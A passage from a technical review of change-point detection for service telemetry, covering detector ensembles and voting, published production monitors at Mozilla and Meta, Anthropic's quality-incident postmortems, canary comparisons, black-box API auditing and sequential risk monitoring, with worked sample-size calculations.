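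A fuller version would use all the correlations instead of only those between neighbours. In *Optimal change point detection in Gaussian processes*, Keshavarz, Scott and Nguyen (2015) studied a likelihood-ratio test that uses the noise's full covariance to detect one lasting shift. They compared it with a CUSUM that ignores the covariance. When the record grows longer and correlations fade quickly enough to have a finite sum, the CUSUM is asymptotically as good, because most pairs of points are nearly uncorrelated. When the analyst samples a fixed period more and more densely, neighbouring points become almost identical, and the CUSUM performs much worse. The paper also proves that the likelihood-ratio test stays near-optimal with a consistent estimate of the covariance.

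A week of telemetry at H = 0.95 looks more like the densely sampled case. Its correlations don't sum to a finite value, and points a day apart still have a correlation of about 0.5. The important baseline missing from the paper was therefore a detector that models the noise. It would probably have beaten the ensemble on the simulated data, although the paper's curves don't allow a direct comparison.

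The advantage shrinks for smaller faults that last a long time, because noise hides their edges. *Bump detection in the presence of dependency* (2019) covers temporary shifts in noise with a finite long-run variance. In its large-sample theory, only that variance matters, and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours raises the amount of data needed about sixfold. Knowing the covariance then helps set the right threshold but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

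### When combining helps

Averaging several detectors reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh split a classifier's error into a part that no method could avoid with the same inputs and an added part that comes from the classifier's own inaccuracy. If N unbiased classifiers have uncorrelated errors, averaging them divides the added part by N and leaves the unavoidable part unchanged.

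If the errors of N detectors have equal variance and pairwise correlation c, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)c)/N times that of one detector. Averaging five detectors with independent errors reduces the variance to 20 percent of a single detector's. With c = 0.8, it reduces the variance only to 84 percent, and adding more detectors can't bring it below 80 percent.

The detectors in this ensemble are likely to be strongly correlated when it matters most. Suppose slow noise lifts the residuals from zero to one standard deviation and holds them there for six hours. A CUSUM with δ = 1 climbs to 36, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic climbs to about 37. Thresholds of 5 and about 6 would give the two the same false-alarm rate on independent noise, so both are far above threshold. The posterior-probability detector is too, so the ensemble counts the same excursion three times.

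The Shewhart chart is the exception, because a residual of one standard deviation is well within its limits. A sudden 3σ fault would show up on it immediately. The ensemble can therefore learn to give less weight to a high CUSUM when no single residual is large, which probably explains some of its gain.

Including past detector values could improve the ensemble further. If the latest Shewhart value has a positive weight and the previous one has an equally large negative weight, the ensemble uses the difference between them. With enough training data, logistic regression could learn the differencing detector by itself. However, the version that Artemov and Burnaev plot for the hard data has p = 0, so it uses no past detector values.

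The false-alarm rate of a voting rule also depends on how correlated the detectors are. If five independent detectors each have a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given week, at least three will raise false alarms together in only about 0.001 percent of weeks. If the detectors are effectively copies of one another, the rate stays at 1 percent. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for finding outliers in past process data, raises an alarm when two of four indicators agree. Because two of the indicators tend to rise together, the method checks the actual false-alarm rate on normal data instead of relying on the formula for independent indicators.

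Voting also does not make an invalid detector valid. Prabashwara and colleagues describe the vote in SCAN as a way to stabilise the results, and their proof for the ensemble follows directly from the proof for each member. If long memory invalidates the proof for the members, it also invalidates the proof for the ensemble.

### Where the labels come from

The ensemble was trained on 1,000 labelled weeks, each containing one fault. A series that fails once a year would take 1,000 years to produce that many faults. An operator can pool incidents from many series, but one outage often affects hundreds of them at once, and together they add little more information for training than one series would.

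The training faults must also resemble future ones. In each simulated data set, all faults in training and testing have the same size and raise the load. A failed router or a broken login page would reduce the number of requests, but the training weeks contain no examples of a drop.

In *Learning Ensembles of Anomaly Detectors on Synthetic Data*, Smolyakov, Sviridenko and colleagues (2019) worked around a shortage of labels by adding artificial faults to clean sensor records from 59 Russian road-weather stations. The faults were single spikes, short drifts and long malfunctions. A logistic regression combining several detectors reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.774 on nine unseen stations, compared with 0.710 for the best single detector.

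On a second data set, from a spacecraft, the learned weights did worse than a plain average of the same detectors, with logistic regression scoring 0.784 and the average 0.968. Smolyakov and colleagues warn that logistic regression easily overfits and that the method depends heavily on how the artificial faults are made.

The ensemble's precision also depends on the base rate of faults. In their test, about 1 percent of the records were faulty, and the chosen ensemble found 75 percent of the faults with 80 percent precision, which means it raised false alarms on roughly 0.2 percent of normal records. If only 0.1 percent of records were faulty, the same detector's precision would fall to about 28 percent.

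Without labels, it is hard to know which detectors to drop from an ensemble. *Less is More* (2015) selects detectors by how well their scores correlate with those of the ensemble so far. This removes detectors that produce nonsense, but under long-memory noise it could also favour detectors that share the same false alarms.

### Later ensembles

Newer work has mostly changed how the votes are combined. Stepikin, Romanenkova and Zaytsev (2025), in *WWAggr*, trained copies of neural-network detectors from different random starting points and ranked six ways of using them, from 1 (best) to 6, across several models and data sets. A single network had an average rank of 4.8. Taking the mean of the copies' outputs ranked 3.1 on average, and taking the median ranked 3.0. Taking the minimum, which signals a change only when every copy does, was worst at 5.1.

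Their own rule had the best average rank, 1.2. It compares the copies' scores in one window with those in the previous window and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ enough. Like differencing, it responds to a change in the scores rather than a high level. Average ranks don't show how large the gain was or how many false alarms an operator would receive.

Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in a setting closer to daily engineering in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*. Eleven Mozilla engineers marked the changes in 174 series of software performance measurements. The researchers then compared 25 detectors and 15 voting schemes with Mozilla's existing method, which is based on a t-test. In the voting schemes, detections within five data points of each other counted as the same change.

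| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's existing method | 0.706 | 99.2% | 57.7% |
| Best single offline detector, tuned | 0.740 | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| Four offline detectors, at least three agree | 0.784 | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| Four offline detectors, all agree | 0.754 | 94.0% | 66.1% |
| Best single online detector, tuned | 0.671 | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Four online detectors, at least two agree | 0.491 | 81.2% | 38.6% |

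Offline voting with three votes required found about as many changes as the best single detector and cut the share of false detections from 24 to 14 percent. Compared with Mozilla's existing method, which had a false share of under 1 percent, voting would detect more regressions but raise more false alarms. Eleven of the twelve engineers surveyed wanted fewer missed regressions, but a team woken at night by live telemetry might prefer fewer false alarms.

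The online vote did much worse than its best member, a Bayesian detector. The other three members were an EWMA chart, a Shewhart chart and a relative of the CUSUM, none of which scored above 0.41 alone. Requiring agreement with these poor detectors mainly discarded the Bayesian detector's correct alarms. When all four had to agree, the scores almost matched those of a method that never raises an alarm.

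The offline gain may be somewhat optimistic, since Besbes and colleagues tuned the detectors, chose the members and scored the votes on the same 174 series. Precision was also scored generously, because a detection counted as correct if any one engineer had marked a change nearby. In a year of real alerts from the existing method, engineers rejected at least 12.5 percent of the alert groups, far more than the share of the method's detections counted as false in the benchmark. When Mozilla began to deploy a vote, the team made all members analyse the same window of data to make their results comparable. This makes the vote easier to explain, but it probably also makes the members' errors more alike.

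An ensemble can also monitor several statistics rather than apply several detectors to one. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) monitored a 0.6-billion-parameter language model during further training, using five statistics that describe how its internal activations spread across their possible directions. For each statistic, one CUSUM tested for a rise and another for a fall. The first of the ten CUSUMs to cross its threshold raised the alarm.

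Wang trained a healthy version of the model three times from different random seeds, set the thresholds on two of the healthy runs, and tested on the third, rotating through all three. The ensemble detected every kind of deliberate damage within 10 to 60 training steps. It also raised a false alarm on every held-out healthy run, after 60, 460 and 450 steps.

The thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations high, so random variation within a run did not cause the three false alarms. Healthy runs settled at slightly different levels, and the differences were larger than the fluctuations within any one run. This resembles the error that a one-day baseline produces under long memory. Measuring each run from its own starting point removed one of the false alarms.

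In these runs, the model's loss on held-out text detected damage better than the ensemble did. The loss crossed its own limit within 10 to 30 steps in every damaged run and never in a healthy one. The ensemble warned earlier in only one of nine cases, by ten steps, but it did help identify the kind of damage, because different faults moved the statistics in different directions.

An any-alarm rule keeps the overall false-alarm probability within 5 percent if each of the ten CUSUMs stays below 0.5 percent on healthy runs, however correlated they are. But with two calibration runs, the measured rate for each CUSUM can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. To be 95 percent confident that one CUSUM meets the limit, an engineer would need about 600 independent healthy runs without a false alarm from it.

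## What incidents and trials of production monitors show

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published reports on two periods in which users received worse answers for weeks before engineers found the causes. The reports provide evidence that faults affecting a small share of traffic are hard to detect because they barely move an average. They don't show whether slowly varying noise hid the faults, because neither report includes a measurement of long-range dependence.

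### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the models:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error starts sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration makes some models insert wrong tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
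| 25–26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposes a compiler bug that can drop the most probable token |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints spike |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and starts to withdraw the new token code |

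Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Its own checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints spiked on 29 August, engineers still did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

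A rough calculation shows why the early complaints were hard to interpret. If users complain about 1 percent of normal answers and 5 percent of faulty ones, a fault in 0.8 percent of answers raises the overall complaint rate from 1 to 1.03 percent, while a fault in 16 percent raises it to 1.64 percent. News, holidays and new customers also affect complaints. If they shift the daily rate by about 5 percent of its average, independently from day to day, the smaller rise would be about three standard errors after 24 days. If the shifts were long-range dependent with H = 0.8, it would be only 1.2 standard errors. No published estimate of H for user feedback seems to exist, so the 1.2 figure is hypothetical.

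### How far a small fault moves an average

If a fault affects a share p of requests and lowers their average score by d, the overall average falls by p × d. Anthropic doesn't report d. The table assumes that 80 percent of answers are normally good. The numbers in brackets are how many randomly chosen answers someone would have to score to detect the drop 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a baseline known exactly.

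| Share of requests affected | 60% of affected answers still good | No affected answers good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points (390,000 answers) | 0.64 points (24,000 answers) |
| 16% | 3.2 points (1,000 answers) | 12.8 points (70 answers) |

Even if every affected answer were useless, the bug of 5 August would have lowered the average by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the sampling noise in the daily 1,000-question evaluation described earlier. An evaluation run on separate test servers won't detect a routing error in production. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

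Splitting the average by server makes such a fault much easier to find. Suppose an operator has ten groups of servers and scores answers to short requests separately for each. If the share of good answers in one group has fallen from 80 to 60 percent, about 50 scores per group, or 500 in total, are enough to detect the drop, even with a 5 percent false-alarm probability divided among the ten tests.

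Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted by the company's programming tool, and some had many. Counting users who receive several bad answers in a row could reveal a fault like this before the average score does. Sticky routing also makes scores from the same conversation depend on each other, so a sample should include only one answer per conversation.

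### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second decline to three changes in its products. The underlying models and the API were unaffected.

| Change | Start | End | Effect on load telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | More cache misses |
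| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | Fewer tokens, as intended |

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but again found the complaints hard to separate from normal variation. At first, neither staff use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

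Load telemetry could have shown all three changes, but two of them moved the metrics in the direction engineers wanted. A change-point alarm on latency in early March would have been statistically correct, but the team would have dismissed it as the expected result of a deliberate change. The remaining change, a bug, is a better candidate for automatic detection. Anthropic believes the extra cache misses it caused explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Monitoring cache misses in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug within days, though Anthropic publishes no figures to check this.

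The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the harm only when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. If that means three percentage points from a baseline of 80 percent, detecting the drop takes about 2,300 questions per version when each version answers different questions. If both versions answer the same questions and their scores differ on 10 percent of them, about 700 questions are enough.

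Running more evaluations also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent evaluations at the 5 percent level, at least one would show a drop by chance 64 percent of the time. A false alarm does little harm here, because removing a line from a prompt is easy.

### False alarms without any long memory

Production monitors can raise many false alarms even when the noise is independent. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard set of census records with 14 features. Each day, a detector compared a new batch of records with a fixed reference. In one part of the study, every batch was a random sample of the reference data, so every alarm was false.

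The worst detector was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in industry. It sorts a feature into ten bins and sums (a − b)·ln(a/b) over the bins, where a and b are a bin's shares of the new and reference data. A value above 0.2 triggers an alarm. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs.

| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
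| 50 | 30 of 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

Chance differences between a batch and the reference always make PSI positive. With a large reference, its average is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. For batches of 50 records, that average is 0.18, close enough to the limit that at least one of 14 features is almost certain to exceed it. For batches of 100, the same approximation predicts alarms on about 7 days, far fewer than the 29 Singh found. Many of the features have rare values, which may leave some bins nearly empty and inflate PSI.

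The low false-alarm counts for the other tests may be misleading. A single test at the 5 percent level should raise false alarms on 1.5 days in 30, but averaged over all batch sizes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised them on 0.22 days and a kernel-based test called MMD on 0.18. Singh writes that a correction for multiple tests substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables list identical counts with and without it. The corrected level in the paper is 0.7 percent, which would give 0.21 days in 30, so both sets of counts may come from the corrected version.

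A test may also raise few alarms because it detects very little. With 200 records a day, MMD missed every shift that Singh introduced into the age feature, even one of 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90 percent of the days with the 20-year shift.

Singh drew the batches independently, so the false alarms come from small samples and repeated testing rather than long memory. Correlated traffic would add to them. Even the 1.6 days at 200 records would mean about 53 false alarms a day across 1,000 monitored models, compared with the earlier budget of two a day.

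### How Meta filters millions of change-points

Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five contain no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

Meta has published unusually detailed counts for its own monitor. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tracks about 800,000 series, including processor use, latency and error rates. It looks for lasting slowdowns caused by code or configuration changes, some as small as 0.005 percent of a service's processor use. The table traces one month of sudden changes on Meta's largest platform for running PHP code, with counts calculated from the ratios in the paper.

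| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| CUSUM-based change-point detector | 3,960,000 |
| Remove changes that went away | 10,800 |
| Remove seasonal changes | 8,500 |
| Remove changes below a minimum size | 5,100 |
| Merge repeats from overlapping time windows | 4,600 |
| Group similar changes | 1,100 |
| Remove costs that only moved between parts of the code | 650 |
| Group again across different measurements | 210 |

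The filter that discards temporary changes removes 99.7 percent of the candidates. It keeps a change if the new values form a pattern unlike anything in the past ten days. Otherwise, the change must be large compared with earlier peaks, persist as a trend and still be present in the last few points. To recognise patterns, it divides the range of values into 20 bands and ignores any band with less than 3 percent of the data, so one odd spike in the history can't make a real slowdown look normal.

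Two earlier versions of this filter failed. The first looked for a second change in the opposite direction, so it discarded real slowdowns whenever the series dipped briefly afterwards. The second compared the latest values with an earlier period, but that period often contained a spike.

The seasonal filter subtracts only the seasonal part of the STL decomposition described earlier. It then compares the medians before and after the change, relative to the size of the remaining noise. Meta also tried a moving average, but found that STL adapted better to small changes in the cycle and was less disturbed by sudden shifts.

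This filtering delays detection. To find slowdowns of 0.005 percent, FBDetect examines a four-hour window and then another six hours to see whether the change persists. A second configuration runs every half hour without the extra wait, but reports only changes of at least 3 percent. An AI service could likewise run a fast monitor for severe faults and a slow one for small, lasting shifts.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the short-lived changes to server failures, maintenance, load spikes and similar events. They don't estimate H, so long memory may also explain some of the changes. Repeated testing certainly contributes, because the detector tests each candidate at the 1 percent level. A correct test at that level, run every two hours on independent noise, would raise an average of 3.6 false alarms per series each month.

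Meta's developers received 217 reports that month, including some about gradual changes. They confirmed 49 as real and 21 as false, marked 123 as resolved without saying which they were, and left 24 untouched. Precision was 70 percent among the reports they judged real or false, but it could be anywhere from 23 to 90 percent among all 217. Only one of the 21 false reports was a temporary spike. Fifteen came from computing work that had moved between parts of the code, and no model of the noise would have prevented those reports.

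FBDetect seems to have missed few serious problems. Meta recorded four performance incidents on this platform in 2023, and FBDetect missed none that it had the data to detect. That count would not include smaller slowdowns that nobody noticed.

False alarms can also make engineers ignore correct ones. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examines 482 cases in which developers ignored a warning from ServiceLab, which tests code before release, and another system, FBDetect, later reported the same change. The slowdown was real in 262 of these cases.

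Meta now connects ServiceLab and FBDetect for machine-learning training. ServiceLab runs benchmarks continuously, FBDetect looks for change-points in the results, and ServiceLab then repeats tests on the suspected code changes to find the cause. In one case, 25 tests in 4.5 hours identified the cause among 11,769 suspected changes. Some false alarms from FBDetect are acceptable because a controlled experiment follows before anyone changes the code.

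Meta (2026) reports that FBDetect now catches thousands of slowdowns a week and that AI agents have cut investigations from hours to minutes. An operator whose agents can reliably dismiss false alarms could accept a higher false-alarm rate in exchange for faster detection.

### Comparing a canary with a concurrent control

A canary is a small group of users or servers that receives a new version first. If the operator compares it with a control group that runs the old version at the same time, anything that affects both groups equally cancels:

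canary: f(t) + L_t + μ + e_t

control: f(t) + L_t + e′_t

difference: μ + e_t − e′_t

Here f(t) is the daily and weekly cycle, L_t is slow noise shared by both groups, μ is the effect of the new version, and e_t and e′_t are noise specific to each group. Neither f(t) nor L_t appears in the difference, so the operator doesn't need to estimate the cycle or H.

Suppose an average quality score of 80 percent drifts by about 2 points from day to day as users ask different things, with H = 0.8. The difference between the average scores for the week before a release and the week after then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the operator instead scores 10,000 answers a day from each of two concurrent groups, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.2 points after a week.

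This works only if the groups are alike. Wang and colleagues report that results from two machines in ServiceLab vary about as much as results from repeated runs on one machine if the two share an instance type, processor architecture, operating-system kernel and region, and have automatic overclocking switched off. With enough repeated trials, ServiceLab can then detect differences as small as 0.01 percent.

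Users are harder to match because a few customers can send most of the requests, as in the Alibaba traffic described earlier. Splitting customers at random could give the groups very different workloads, and each group's slow noise would remain in the difference between them. Assigning individual conversations at random avoids most of this problem. Averages or rates are also better to compare than request counts, which depend on group size.

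Even with a concurrent control, detecting a rare fault takes a large sample. An operator would have to score about 770,000 answers in each group to detect the 0.16-point drop in the earlier example. Anthropic was already releasing changes to canary groups before the 2025 bugs, but this did not prevent them. The length of the comparison also matters. The March 2026 bug appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, so a trial shorter than that would have missed it. Anthropic has since announced longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

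Once everyone has the new version, no control group remains. To detect later faults, the operator can keep a small group on the old version or send test prompts to the service.

### Sending randomly chosen test prompts

Operators choose the test prompts, so they can keep the sampling noise independent by drawing fresh prompts at random, as in the daily evaluation described earlier. This works even when real traffic has long memory. The servers can still add correlated noise if heavy load affects their answers.

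Researchers have used this approach to test whether the application programming interface (API) through which programs send requests to a model still serves the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token and compares the average logarithm of the token probabilities over time. These values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, but the test can detect a single step of further training and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

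Many APIs return only text, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 0.01, a change of 0.01 in the difference between the two tokens' scores moves the probability of one from 50 to 73 percent. About 27 one-token requests would detect that shift 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent significance level. On most other prompts, the model would return the same token before and after the change, so the requests would not detect it.

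Such sensitive tests also detect harmless updates. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a related problem, because honest providers of the same model use different temperatures, penalties for repetition and default instructions. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and proceeds as follows:

1. Send 200 prompts and measure how surprising each answer is under the advertised model.
2. Choose the temperature at which the answers are, on average, as surprising as expected. This absorbs most differences in settings.
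3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a limit that would give at most 5 percent false alarms under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. The table gives the share of audits that caught a provider secretly answering some requests with another model. Each row uses the main substitute model for that test.

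| Test | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers up to 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, answers up to 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma, answers up to 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, answers up to 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The test almost completely failed in one case, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release on the developer's own platform, with the longer answers. It detected none of the replacements at 10 percent and only 7 percent of them at 25 percent.

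Allowing for legitimate differences in configuration can make a test much weaker. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API with a reference model under identical settings. When *API-TAIL* calibrated an adapted version of that test across all legitimate configurations, the adapted test detected no replacements at 10 percent with 200 requests.

A fault in 0.8 percent of requests would be harder still to detect. An audit of 200 prompts would encounter it 1.6 times on average, and 20 percent of such audits would miss it entirely. Sticky routing makes this worse, because it may send all the prompts in one session to the same healthy server. An operator would need about 370 separate sessions for a 95 percent chance of reaching a misrouted server at least once.

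An audit of 200 prompts costs under $0.16 in API charges, so running it daily is affordable. But if each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 30 daily tests with fresh prompts have a 79 percent chance of at least one.

### Limiting false alarms over the whole run

Some sequential tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to an error rate, or any other loss between 0 and 1:

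1. Before deployment, calculate an upper bound U_0 on the normal error rate from labelled examples.
2. At each later step t, calculate a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t exceeds U_0 + ε, where ε is the largest increase the operator will tolerate.

The first bound fails with probability at most δ_S. The lower bounds are wide enough that the probability of any of them ever failing is at most δ_T. A false alarm requires at least one of these bounds to fail, so its probability over the whole run is at most δ_S + δ_T.

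The wider bounds slow detection. Suppose the true error rate is 50 percent, the alarm limit is 42 percent, and the operator labels one answer per step. With δ_T at 5 percent, Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula gives an alarm after about 280 labels, even with the best choice of its tuning parameter. A single preplanned test at the 5 percent level would have an even chance of detecting the excess with about 100 labels.

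To get more from each label, the method also uses answers that only an automatic judge has checked. If the judge marks 12 percent of the unlabelled answers as wrong, and marks 10 percent of the labelled answers as wrong when 20 percent actually are, the corrected estimate of the error rate is 12 + (20 − 10) = 22 percent. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, so a poor judge slows detection but doesn't affect the guarantee.

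In a trial with a small language model that answered questions, harder questions began at step 200. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers. The true average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. With both kinds of answer, the monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using the labelled answers alone. The gain is modest partly because the corrected estimate has a wider possible range than a simple error rate, which loosens the bound.

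In a separate test with no harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout. However, the default settings allow a total false-alarm probability of 25 percent, or up to 250 false alarms across 1,000 series over the whole run. An operator could choose a stricter limit, but detection would take longer.

A more serious drawback is that the monitor tests the average since deployment, so a fault that begins late must outweigh a long healthy history. In the trial, the average took 80 steps to pass the limit after a change at step 200. After the same change at step 2,000, it would take 800 steps, and a transient change might end before then. Restarting the monitor at each release keeps the history short, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

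### Which dependence the guarantee allows

The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call assumption-free requires the examples within each step to be independent draws from that step's distribution. The distribution of requests and answers may change from step to step in any way, including through daily cycles and slow drift. Ten consecutive answers from one conversation would not be independent, so the bounds could be too narrow.

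An operator can largely meet the condition by choosing answers at random from all the traffic in each step, because the random choices are unrelated even when users' requests are strongly related. Slow variation in what users ask then becomes part of the error rate that the monitor measures, instead of noise in the measurement. Long memory in that variation therefore doesn't break the guarantee.

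A monitor that tolerates changes up to a size ε can still raise alarms that nobody needs to act on. Suppose the daily error rate varies by 2 points with H = 0.8, and the operator takes the normal rate from one week. That week's average typically differs from the long-run average by about 1.4 points. If ε is 1 point, the monitor could eventually raise an alarm even though the system has no fault. Under the monitor's guarantee, this alarm is correct because the error rate really is higher than in the baseline week. The operator therefore must set ε above the normal slow variation, which requires months of scores or a deliberate decision about how large a decline matters.

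In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) suggests including the dependence between interactions in the model and looking for changes in the distribution of a quality score given everything that came before it. The order of interactions matters because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed their results into later prompts, so tests that treat interactions as interchangeable are hard to justify.

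For slow noise, Xie's proposal means testing whether each new score differs from what earlier scores predict. This would prevent many alarms from predictable drift, but a lasting fault would soon affect the predictions too. As with fractional differencing, the monitor would have to detect a shift that fades from the forecast errors. Xie's article reports no experiments, and the method would need enough quality scores to estimate how they depend on past ones.
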